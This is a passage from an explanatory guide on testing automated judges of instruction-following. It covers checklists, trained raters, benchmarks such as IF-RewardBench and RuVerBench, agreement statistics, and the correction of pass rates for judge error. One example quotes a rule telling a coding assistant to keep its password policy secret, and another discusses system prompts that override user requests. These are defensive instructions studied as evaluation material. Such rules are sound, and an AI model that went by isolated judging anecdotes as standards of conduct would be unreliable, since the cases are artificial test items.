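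The builder of a checklist also has to decide whether the judge should answer all the items at once or one at a time. Wen and colleagues tested both methods with eight general models. Models that reason at length before answering mostly did better with the whole list; o4-mini's average F1 score, for example, rose from 0.83 to 0.85. Most of the others did better with one item at a time, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.79 to 0.77 when it had the whole list. These differences are small, so it may be reasonable to choose based on cost.

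### A small rater trained on human verdicts

A builder can train a model specifically to rate responses instead of prompting a general one. Xu, Lo and colleagues (2024) did this for text revision in *KIWI*. Researchers in language technology asked three chatbots to improve long answers to research questions, with instructions such as "Please shorten the answer to a maximum of 6 paragraphs". The person who gave each instruction then rated the revision good, neutral or bad, for 1,260 revisions in total.

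Xu and colleagues merged "neutral" and "bad" into one label, and split the revisions into 888 for training, 186 for validation and 186 for testing. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to predict the label. They also prompted GPT-4 to predict it with no examples, with one, and with the ten training revisions whose instructions were most similar. For the human row in the table, other people rated 65 revisions again. Precision is the share of revisions a rater called good that the original person also called good, and recall is the share of good revisions that the rater found.

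| Rater | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Called good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not good" | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Random guessing | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 38% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 75% |
| GPT-4, one example | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 65% |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 40% |
| T5-large, trained | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 24% |
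| Second person | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 46% |

The T5 row here reorders the published values, which were a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 score of 0.37. An F1 score always lies between precision and recall, so the published values must be in the wrong order. The new order fits the accuracy and the share called good. Xu and colleagues also write that GPT-4 without examples did slightly worse than always choosing the more common label, but in their table it did ten points better.

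GPT-4 without examples was about as accurate as T5, and with 186 test items, even GPT-4's best result isn't clearly better than T5's. But they erred in opposite directions. People rated about 47% of the test revisions good, while GPT-4 accepted 75% and T5 accepted 24%. Their estimates of how often chatbots comply would therefore differ by a factor of three.

The 80% accuracy in the human row is less impressive than it looks next to the other accuracies. The row's figures imply that the original raters called only about 21 of the 65 revisions good, so always answering "not good" would have matched them 68% of the time.

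The task is hard partly because the rater has to compare two long texts. In 31% of the unsatisfactory revisions, the main fault was an unrequested change. A checklist limited to what the instruction says would miss this, so for editing tasks it makes sense to add a standing item for whether the rest of the text stayed the same.

### Learning from pairs

Mehri and Shwartz (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning*, trained a smaller model, BART-base, to score good outputs above bad ones. They collected 229,104 pairs of outputs from earlier human evaluations, covering 22 criteria such as grammaticality and the helpfulness of advice. The model reads a description of the criterion, the context and one output, and returns a number *r*. It does this for both outputs, and training reduces the loss

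*L* = log(1 + exp(*r*_bad − *r*_good))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the good output scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the bad one does. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. To turn such a rater into a pass-or-fail test, someone has to choose a cut-off using labelled responses.

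Mehri and Shwartz trained BART to pick the better of two outputs, a task where random guessing is right half the time. It averaged 63.2% accuracy when they trained a separate version for each criterion and 68.8% when they trained one version on all of them. On criteria left out of training, it averaged only 54.9%, even though it was given a plain-language description of each one. A rater this small can't be expected to judge a new requirement from a written description alone.

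### Learning from a model's own ratings

Human ratings are expensive, and Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, tried to do without them. Their method, Self-J, works as follows:

1. A chatbot answers 30,000 instructions that already have reference answers.
2. The same chatbot compares each of its answers with the reference and rates it from 1 to 10.
3. An embedding model measures how similar in meaning the answer and the reference are.
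4. A weighted average of the rating and the similarity becomes the training score.
5. A new judge model learns to predict this score, including when it can't see the reference.

The reference makes the ratings useful. When five chatbots rated their own answers, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.48 with GPT-4's if they could see a reference and 0.11 if they couldn't. Self-J's judge reached 0.59 without a reference, higher than two judges of similar size trained on GPT-4's verdicts, which scored 0.44 and 0.53.

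GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and supplied both the 150 ratings used to choose the weights and the test ratings, and no people took part in the comparison. The results therefore show that Self-J can imitate GPT-4 fairly well without copying its scores directly, but not that Self-J's judgments match a person's. The ratings also cover creativity, depth and level of detail, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a response followed the instruction.

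### Critics for checklists

More recent trained raters are much larger and give a verdict on each item in a checklist. Wen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter rater on 55,000 instructions with two responses each. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote five critiques of every response. Two other models then checked the critiques, a script checked lengths, and a majority vote settled each verdict. Wen and colleagues dropped verdicts with less than 75% agreement. They read a sample of 353 final verdicts and found 96% correct.

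The critic first learned to reproduce the filtered critiques. It then learned from pairs of critiques that differed only on items where one had the wrong verdict, so that it would learn only from the mistakes.

The finished critic had an average F1 score of 0.866 on four test sets, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro (0.857) and o4-mini (0.849). It led on two sets, one of which used checklists from Wen and colleagues' own generator, and trailed Gemini 3 Pro on the other two. Overall, the models seem about equal, which is still a good result for a critic that anyone can download and run.

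He and colleagues used human verdicts instead. Annotators marked each checklist item for thousands of responses and explained their verdicts. The researchers first trained Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model from Meta, to imitate about 5,000 of these evaluations. They then trained it on about 14,000 more prompts, rewarding it for the share of its verdicts that matched the expert's. Its F1 score on new human labels rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second.

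On the same labels, o3-mini scored 0.723. The official AdvancedIF scores come from the same model, so they contain a good deal of judging error, and the all-or-nothing rule makes each error matter more. He and colleagues' F1 scores aren't comparable with Wen and colleagues' because the two teams used different responses and checklists. Both teams later used their raters to provide rewards for training other models.

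### Scores from a model's own probabilities

Some metrics don't ask a model for a verdict at all. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and *perplexity* summarises how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of *n* words or word pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the probability of piece *t* given everything before it. Fluent, ordinary text has low perplexity, whether or not it follows the instruction. A notice with the wrong day is about as predictable as one with the right day. In Ye and Ng's tests, perplexity had an average correlation of only 0.12 with GPT-4's ratings.

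Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, found a better way to use these probabilities. To check whether a text is positive, they add a sentence with a gap, such as "It was ___", and compare how likely the model is to fill it with "good" or "bad":

score = *P*(good) / (*P*(good) + *P*(bad))

If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the score is 0.75. The wording of the added sentence can affect the result, so Ke and colleagues used 72 combinations of sentences and label words for sentiment. They gave more weight to those whose label words were likely to fill the gap. Other versions of the method check whether each sentence fits the rest of the text and whether the text fits a given opening.

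On texts meant to be about a certain topic, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.11 or less for perplexity. The method needs no training data, but it covers only attributes that a few contrasting words can express. A builder could test the caretaker's notice by comparing "friendly" with "rude", but there is no obvious pair of words for "gives the hours as nine until noon" or "has under 50 words". The builder also needs access to the model's probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide.

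Probabilities can also make a judge's score finer. Self-J's judge multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the results, instead of reporting only the most likely rating. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the score is 6.7. Two responses that would both have received a 6 can then get different scores.

### Cost, repeatability and reach

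Prompted judges cost almost nothing to set up, but every verdict costs money. Qin and colleagues paid about eight cents per response for GPT-4 in 2023. Scoring one model on AdvancedIF takes roughly 12,400 verdicts, and asking about each item separately means sending the conversation again every time. Trained raters cost more to set up but less to run. Collecting KIWI cost $2,240, including writing the instructions, but once trained, T5-large can score new revisions for little more than the price of electricity. A trained rater is therefore worth considering mainly when there are many similar responses to score.

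A hosted judge can also change, a problem that using a downloaded judge avoids. Qin and colleagues named the exact version they used, gpt-4-0314, and anyone publishing scores should do the same, although this helps only until the provider withdraws that version. Han and Kim found that different judges can rank the same chatbots differently, which is a reason not to compare scores from before and after a change. The safest approach is to save all the responses so that the new judge can score the old ones again. Rescoring a fixed set of a few hundred responses will also show which kinds of verdict have shifted.

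Prompted judges can be used most widely, while trained raters can fail badly outside their training data. Ke and colleagues trained a topic classifier on news articles, and it was 91.5% accurate on other articles from the same collection. But on text written by language models, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings, lower than that of the method with no training.

Larger raters with more varied training seem to work better on material they weren't trained on. Wen and colleagues' critic still performed well on instructions from three benchmarks outside its training data, and Self-J's judges could usually rate chatbots other than the one they had learned from. KIWI's T5 has no comparable test, and it was trained only on answers to research questions about language technology. Before using it on the caretaker's notices, someone would have to label a sample of notices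 by hand and check how often it was right.

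## Testing a proxy against human judgement

The same basic test works for any proxy, whether it is a selector, a verifier or a judge model:

1. Draw a sample of responses from the models and instructions that the proxy will score.
2. Have at least two people label each response independently, without seeing the proxy's verdict.
3. Measure how often these people agree, then settle the cases where they don't.
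4. Run the proxy on the same sample and compare its verdicts with the settled labels.

### Getting labels worth comparing with

The sampling method affects what the test can show. Hida and colleagues chose their 45 story endings based on whether the selector had accepted or rejected them, so rejected endings were far more common in the sample than in normal use. Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated directly from such a sample. A random sample avoids this problem but may contain few violations, which makes the specificity estimate less precise. For example, if 50 of 200 responses are non-compliant and the proxy rejects 80% of those, its estimated specificity of 80% has a standard error of almost six percentage points.

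Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over the labels for RuVerBench, the benchmark in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of its 2,458 items tests whether a judge can tell if a long research report or a coding agent's log meets one requirement. The researchers first removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. They hired annotators after a trial on a small set and gave them further training. Two separate groups then labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

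Human labels can be used to test a proxy only if the people labelling agree with one another. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that people who labelled research questions in astronomy agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.17). The paper concludes that these labels can't validate any judge, and recommends fewer categories with conditions that a rater can check.

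Agreement among raters also depends on the question they answer. In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2023), three people rated each of 900 summaries for the riSum dataset. They judged whether the summary followed the instruction, yes or no, and scored how well it did so from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question and 0.11 for the scale. These results favor the yes-or-no question when the goal is to measure a pass rate.

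### What the agreement figures mean

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of the proxy's verdicts that match the labels. A useless proxy can still score high on it. In *IF-RewardBench*, responses meet 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marks every constraint as met would be 74.6% accurate without finding any violations.

The table compares this judge with two other invented ones on 1,000 constraints, of which 746 are met.

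| | Always yes | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met constraints accepted, of 746 | 746 | 720 | 596 |
| Violations caught, of 254 | 0 | 90 | 214 |
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| F1 on violations | 0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The lenient and strict judges have the same accuracy but differ on the other three measures. The lenient judge misses almost two thirds of the violations.

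*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Always giving the same answer, or guessing at random, scores 50% however common violations are.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The lenient judge gives a yes verdict 88.4% of the time, while the correct verdict is yes 74.6% of the time. If its verdicts were unrelated to the correct ones, the two would still match 0.884 × 0.746 + 0.116 × 0.254 ≈ 69% of the time. The observed agreement is 81%, so the judge's kappa is (0.81 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.39.

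*F1 on violations* is the F1 score used earlier for model-written checks, but with caught violations instead of correct accepts as the true positives. It ignores the met constraints that the judge correctly accepts, which are usually easy to judge and make up most of the cases.

Kappa and F1 both depend on how common violations are, so they are hard to compare across datasets. In the first round of annotation for *IF-RewardBench*, for example, two annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts with a kappa of 0.67, while in a later check agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.87. The three-point rise in agreement can't account for the whole increase in kappa. The figures are consistent with responses meeting about 86% of constraints in the first round, before the researchers filtered the data, and 74.6% afterwards. The later check also compared annotators' verdicts with final labels they had helped to correct,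 so 0.67 is the better estimate of how far independent readers agree.

Instead of accuracy, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports a judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. These rates don't change just because the sample contains more violations, and together they show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict.

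For rankings, the usual measure is *Kendall's tau*. It compares every pair of items and counts how many the proxy puts in the same order as people (*C*) and how many in the opposite order (*D*). Without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Han and Kim's two best judges each put 2 of 36 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order, which gives a tau of 0.89. Their worst judge put 15 pairs in the wrong order, which gives 0.17.

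Ties are common when a score is the share of five or six constraints that a response meets. A version called τ_b allows for them:

τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*₁)(*C* + *D* + *T*₂))

Here *T*₁ is the number of pairs that only the proxy ties, and *T*₂ is the number that only people tie. A proxy that gives many responses the same score is penalised.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, points out that a grader's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if the grader is always too strict by the same amount, and that such a grader would fail some students who should pass.

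### Two tests from 2023

Zeng and colleagues' 419 pairs of responses, mentioned earlier for their high human agreement, make up a benchmark called LLMBar. The judge has to pick the response in each pair that follows the instruction.

Zeng and colleagues took 100 pairs from existing datasets and cleaned them up. They designed the other 319 to be misleading. For the largest group of these, they took an instruction and found a similar but different one. The correct response was a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and the wrong response was a good answer to the similar one, usually from a stronger model. They then discarded most of the candidates that ChatGPT judged correctly and checked the rest by hand.

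They also tried several ways of prompting the judge. These are GPT-4's results on the misleading pairs:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose the better response | 73.1% |
| The same, with general rules such as putting the instruction first | 80.8% |
| Rules, and explain before choosing | 76.6% |
| Rules, and compare both orders before deciding | 80.1% |
| Rules, and first write criteria and a model answer | 82.8% |

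Expert annotators agreed on 95% of a sample of these pairs. ChatGPT did worse than chance, partly because the researchers had deliberately kept the pairs it tended to get wrong.

These results are now out of date. When *IF-RewardBench* reran the misleading pairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%. The finding that explanations hurt also seems outdated, since newer models are trained to reason before they answer. On the newer benchmark, turning off this reasoning lowered one model's tau from 0.42 to 0.28.

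riSum tests judges on single responses as well as rankings. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each of 100 emails, news articles, reviews and other documents, and three models answered each one. Most raters accepted about 88% of the answers, so a judge that always said yes would have been 88% accurate. Skopek and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often an evaluator scored a compliant answer above a non-compliant one, with 50% as chance.

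The paper's best evaluator, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that rated each answer seven times, scored 81.7%. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, scored 79.5% with GPT-4's answers as references, and the gap is too small to show which is better. Both were poor at ranking the three answers to the same instruction, with taus of about 0.26 and 0.29. Word count did worse than chance at identifying compliant answers, so the raters weren't simply rewarding length.

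### Ranking responses to the same instruction

*IF-RewardBench* is a much harder test of ranking. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come from longer conversations and 247 involve a system prompt. All the responses to one instruction come from the same model and tend to be similar in style and quality, so preferring polished writing doesn't help a judge much.

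Annotators decided whether each response met each constraint. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. For example, a notice that leaves out the hours ranks below a complete one, and it is not ranked against one that is complete but rude. Two annotators checked every pair, and the researchers kept the 71.2% that both approved.

In the main test, the judge gets the checklist and gives a verdict on each constraint. The share of constraints passed determines the ranking.

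| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on violations | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The judges' scores in the first column are close together, and always saying yes would score about 0.85. The judges differ in how well they find violations. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.609 would mean that 80% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.755 would mean 88%. The human row comes from a fresh team of annotators whose work was checked by inspectors, so its scores are probably better than one person reading alone would get.

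The eight reward models did far worse, with the best reaching a tau of 0.133. They rate the whole response and can't use a checklist, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609. A fairer comparison is with Gemini 3 Flash, which still scored much higher than the reward models when it compared whole responses (0.513). With the checklist, it scored 0.572.

The best of those reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, had scored 88.1% on LLMBar's misleading pairs. It apparently detects when a response answers a different request, but not when one of eight similar drafts misses a constraint. The second task is closer to what a developer needs when comparing good models.

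Judges did worst on stylistic constraints and on situational ones, which require an understanding of the social context. They did better on numerical and format constraints. They also did worse when there were more constraints, when constraints depended on one another, and when stronger models had written the responses. The effect of model strength is a particular problem when the proxy is used to rank models, because its errors then differ from one model to the next.

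In about a fifth of the instructions with system prompts, the user often asks for something the system prompt forbids. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user, which caused some of the errors. GLM-4.6's tau on these instructions was −0.57, so it would have done better by reversing its choices.

### Checking verdicts on single requirements

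Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts, each about whether a response meets one checklist item. They started with 20,685 items and used language models to find the difficult ones:

1. Four judge models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each assessed whole checklists. Pan and colleagues dropped every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judged the remaining items one at a time and explained their verdicts. Items on which they now agreed became the easy part, with 2,034 verdicts.
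3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the explanations for the other items and gave their own verdicts. Where these two agreed, the item joined the hard part, with 1,452 verdicts. The rest were left out.

The scores are balanced accuracy:

| Judge | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
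| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

The hard part contains only items that four judges had disagreed about twice, so GPT-4o's score of 56%, barely above guessing, doesn't mean that it gets 44% of ordinary checklist items wrong. At least one judge must have been wrong on each hard item, so the four judges' average score couldn't exceed 75% if they repeated their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, so its low score is partly a result of this selection. The easy part also leaves out every item the judges agreed on at first, so neither part measures the average error rate on ordinary items.

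o3 had the top score, 84.8%, but it also helped to make the labels. Pan and colleagues had people label a separate set of 506 verdicts, and o3 matched the human labels on 79.9% of the disputed ones. That is probably a fairer estimate, although the items differ. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the labelling, so its 83.0% is better evidence that some newer judges can handle difficult items.

The labels also contain errors. When two people checked a random sample of 160, their verdicts matched 85% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with these people would therefore score about 85% on a similar sample, and differences of a few points between high-scoring judges mean little.

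Training a judge on another model's verdicts and then testing it on more of them creates a similar problem. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters on GPT-4o's verdicts, and it matched 87.5% of the GPT-4o verdicts used to test it. As with Self-J, this figure measures how well the judge imitates another model. The researchers state that GPT-4o's verdicts aren't human truth, and their own check of 600 verdicts agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time.

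The types of item that were hard for judges differ somewhat from those in IF-RewardBench. GPT-4o was least accurate on form (lengths, formats and order), at 67.0%, and reached 74.7% on style, whereas o3-mini was more accurate on form (87.3%) than on style (78.5%). This is probably because o3-mini reasons before it answers and can count as it goes, but has no similar way to check tone.

### One item at a time or the whole checklist

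Pan and colleagues also compared the two ways of using a checklist. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it judged items one at a time and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. In both cases the model explained its verdicts.

The benchmark's design exaggerates this gap. An item is in it only because judges reading whole checklists disagreed about it. The labels in the easy part are also the verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other judges gave when they read items one at a time. GPT-4.1 naturally matches those labels well when it works the same way again:

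| | One at a time | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, easy part | 95.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard part | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, easy part | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, hard part | 62.8% | 57.6% |

Qwen2.5-32B did not help make the labels and still did better with single items, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than the 12 points seen with GPT-4.1.

Other studies suggest that the effect of judging all the criteria together depends on the judge and the text. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), doing so lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. A small judge gave more yes verdicts, while a larger one changed less. Peng and colleagues found small, mixed effects on research reports. On coding logs, which are about seven times as long, every model they tested lost accuracy once it had to check four or five requirements together, often by more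 than ten points. A strong judge can probably handle the whole list for a text as short as the caretaker's notice. A builder with a labelled sample can use it to compare joint and separate judging.

The choice can also change published scores. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses from one model. When the judges graded whole checklists without explanations, the model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded single items with explanations, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

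### Judges released later in 2026

Newer judge models come close to human accuracy on RuVerBench. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. The human scores probably come from the same annotators whose labels Peng and colleagues combined into the answer key. That would give people an advantage and make the judges' results more impressive. But the researchers had removed ambiguous requirements, and the texts are long and technical, so judges may be less accurate when assessing the tone of a short notice.

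No judge was best on both research reports and coding logs. GPT-5.4 came fifth on the reports, where it tended to accept partial answers. On the logs it was too strict and often treated optional steps as required. Prompting judges to require explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on a sample of coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A test result therefore applies only to the model, prompt and kind of text tested, and the builder needs to repeat the test after changing any of them.

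Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three fast, cheap judges from the second half of the year: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, the judges matched human labels 70% to 80% of the time. These rates are well below the RuVerBench scores, though the judges, texts and measures differ.

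A useful check for a builder is to compare the proxy with rules that don't read the response at all. On one set of ratings of chatbot replies, always predicting the same rating matched people 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the three judges did. On another set, of answers to questions from Reddit, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68.1% of the time, and none of the judges was significantly more accurate. If a proxy can't beat such a rule, its accuracy is little evidence that it can judge a response.

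### Agreement between proxies

Rao and Callison-Burch's results are strong evidence against checking one judge against another instead of against human labels. On the mistakes about which Jev, a commercial decision model, was most confident, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors had been independent. On all seven sets with graded ratings, the judges also agreed more with one another than with people.

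The three leading judges tested by Peng and colleagues also shared mistakes, but far less often than the judges in the other study. Their errors on research reports overlapped by an average of 16.1%. Because these judges made few errors, the overlap would have been below 10% if the errors had been independent. Clear requirements may leave less room for judges to make the same misreading.

A second judge can help find some errors, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove they are right. In the astronomy study, two leading models from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60 on questions where people barely agreed.

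A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating a judgement measures only how stable it is. In Peng and colleagues' tests, taking the majority of three to five verdicts improved accuracy, especially on coding logs, because it removed some random errors. More votes added little because they can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

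### Reading the disagreements

Agreement figures don't show why a proxy and people differ, so someone should read the cases where they do. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people less on instruction-following than on the other criteria. In 176 cases, the judge rated the link between instruction and response as strong and people rated it as weak. Many of these cases followed the same pattern. For example, when the instruction was "Explain a belief", the response defined the word "belief". The judge accepted this, but people had expected an explanation of a particular belief. Apart from this difference in interpretation, agreement was close to that on the other criteria.

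Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. Judges accepted responses that met only part of a requirement, or added conditions the requirement didn't contain. In one example, a coding assistant was instructed never to reveal passwords and to keep that rule secret. When the user asked for a password, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had kept its instructions secret, and it wrongly passed the response because the assistant hadn't revealed the password.

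Some disagreements are mistakes by the annotators, and others come from a vague checklist item. The builder can correct the labels, rewrite the item or change the judge's prompt. After any such change, the final test needs a new sample. Otherwise the proxy may do well only because the builder has already fixed its errors on the responses being tested.

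## From a proxy's pass rate to an estimate of true compliance

A proxy's pass rate can differ from true compliance for two reasons. A test has a limited number of questions, so part of any score is luck, and the proxy also makes mistakes. A longer test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the proxy's mistakes.

### How much of a gap is luck

On the 333 story questions used by Hida and colleagues, Mistral-7B scored 0.891 and Llama3-8B scored 0.867, a lead of eight questions. The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* questions, which measures how far the score typically lands from its long-run value, is

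SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 0.0171 for Mistral-7B and 0.0186 for Llama3-8B. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0171² + 0.0186²) ≈ 0.025

The gap of 0.024 is therefore about one standard error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from a lead of 2.6 percentage points for Llama3-8B to a lead of 7.4 for Mistral-7B.

The scores aren't really independent, because both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and working out the standard error from those differences. Questions that both models pass or both fail then add nothing to the noise. If only Mistral-7B passes *b* questions and only Llama3-8B passes *c*, the paired standard error is

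√(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²)/*n*)

If the models disagreed on 12 questions and Mistral-7B passed ten of them, the standard error would be 0.010, and the same eight-question lead would be 2.3 standard errors. If they disagreed on 40 questions, split 24 to 16, the lead would be only 1.3 standard errors. Hida and colleagues published totals, not results for each question, so nobody else can do this calculation.

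Wang (2025) provides a rule of thumb for such cases in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. That would be 0.017 to 0.019 here, so the lead could still easily be luck. Under this rule, Miller's sample-size formula suggests that a test would need about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.4 points.

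Having each model answer each question several times would also help. Wang found that randomness in a model's own answers usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the models' results by question reduced the standard error of a typical difference from 6 points to 4. Averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to 1 or 2.

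Most of the stories have three or four questions, and a model that misreads a story may fail all of them. Miller therefore treats the questions about one passage as a group when calculating the standard error. This raised the standard error by 10% on the RACE high-school exams but tripled it on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage.

### How the proxy's mistakes change the pass rate

Let *θ* be true compliance, *q*₁ the proxy's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The proxy accepts a share *q*₁ of the compliant responses. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − *q*₀ of the others. Its expected pass rate is therefore

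*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their main example. It would give these pass rates:

| True compliance | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The proxy overestimates compliance for models whose true compliance rate is below 75% and underestimates it for models above that rate. At 75%, the two kinds of error cancel. A model that never complied would still pass 30% of the time, and one that always complied would appear to fail one request in ten.

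The true gap between 60% and 90% is 30 points, but the proxy reports 18. Rearranging the formula shows why:

*p* = (1 − *q*₀) + (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)*θ*

The factor in front of *θ* is *Youden's J*, a measure from medical testing. It equals 0.6 here, so every true gap shrinks to 60% of its size in the pass rate. *J* is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for one that accepts compliant and non-compliant responses at the same rate. Balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1)/2, so it contains the same information.

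Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy, because a judge with a high *J* preserves more of the true gap between models. They simulated 100,000 cases in which someone chooses one of three judges to rank five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for the judge with the highest F1. But each simulated judge had the same error rates on every model, whereas a real judge's error rates often differ between models.

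### Working backwards to true compliance

Solving the formula for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For a pass rate of 66%, this is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60, the true rate in the table.

In practice, a builder has to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the proxy have labelled. If it contains *m*₁ compliant and *m*₀ non-compliant responses, and the proxy has scored *n* others, the approximate variance of the corrected estimate is

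[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

The first term comes from the limited number of scored responses, and the other two from the limited number of human labels. Dividing by *J*² magnifies all three, so a weak proxy gives a very uncertain estimate even after correction.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen responses and find 120 compliant, and the proxy accepts 66% of 1,000 others. The corrected estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Running the proxy on a million responses would only narrow that to 8.6 points either way, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

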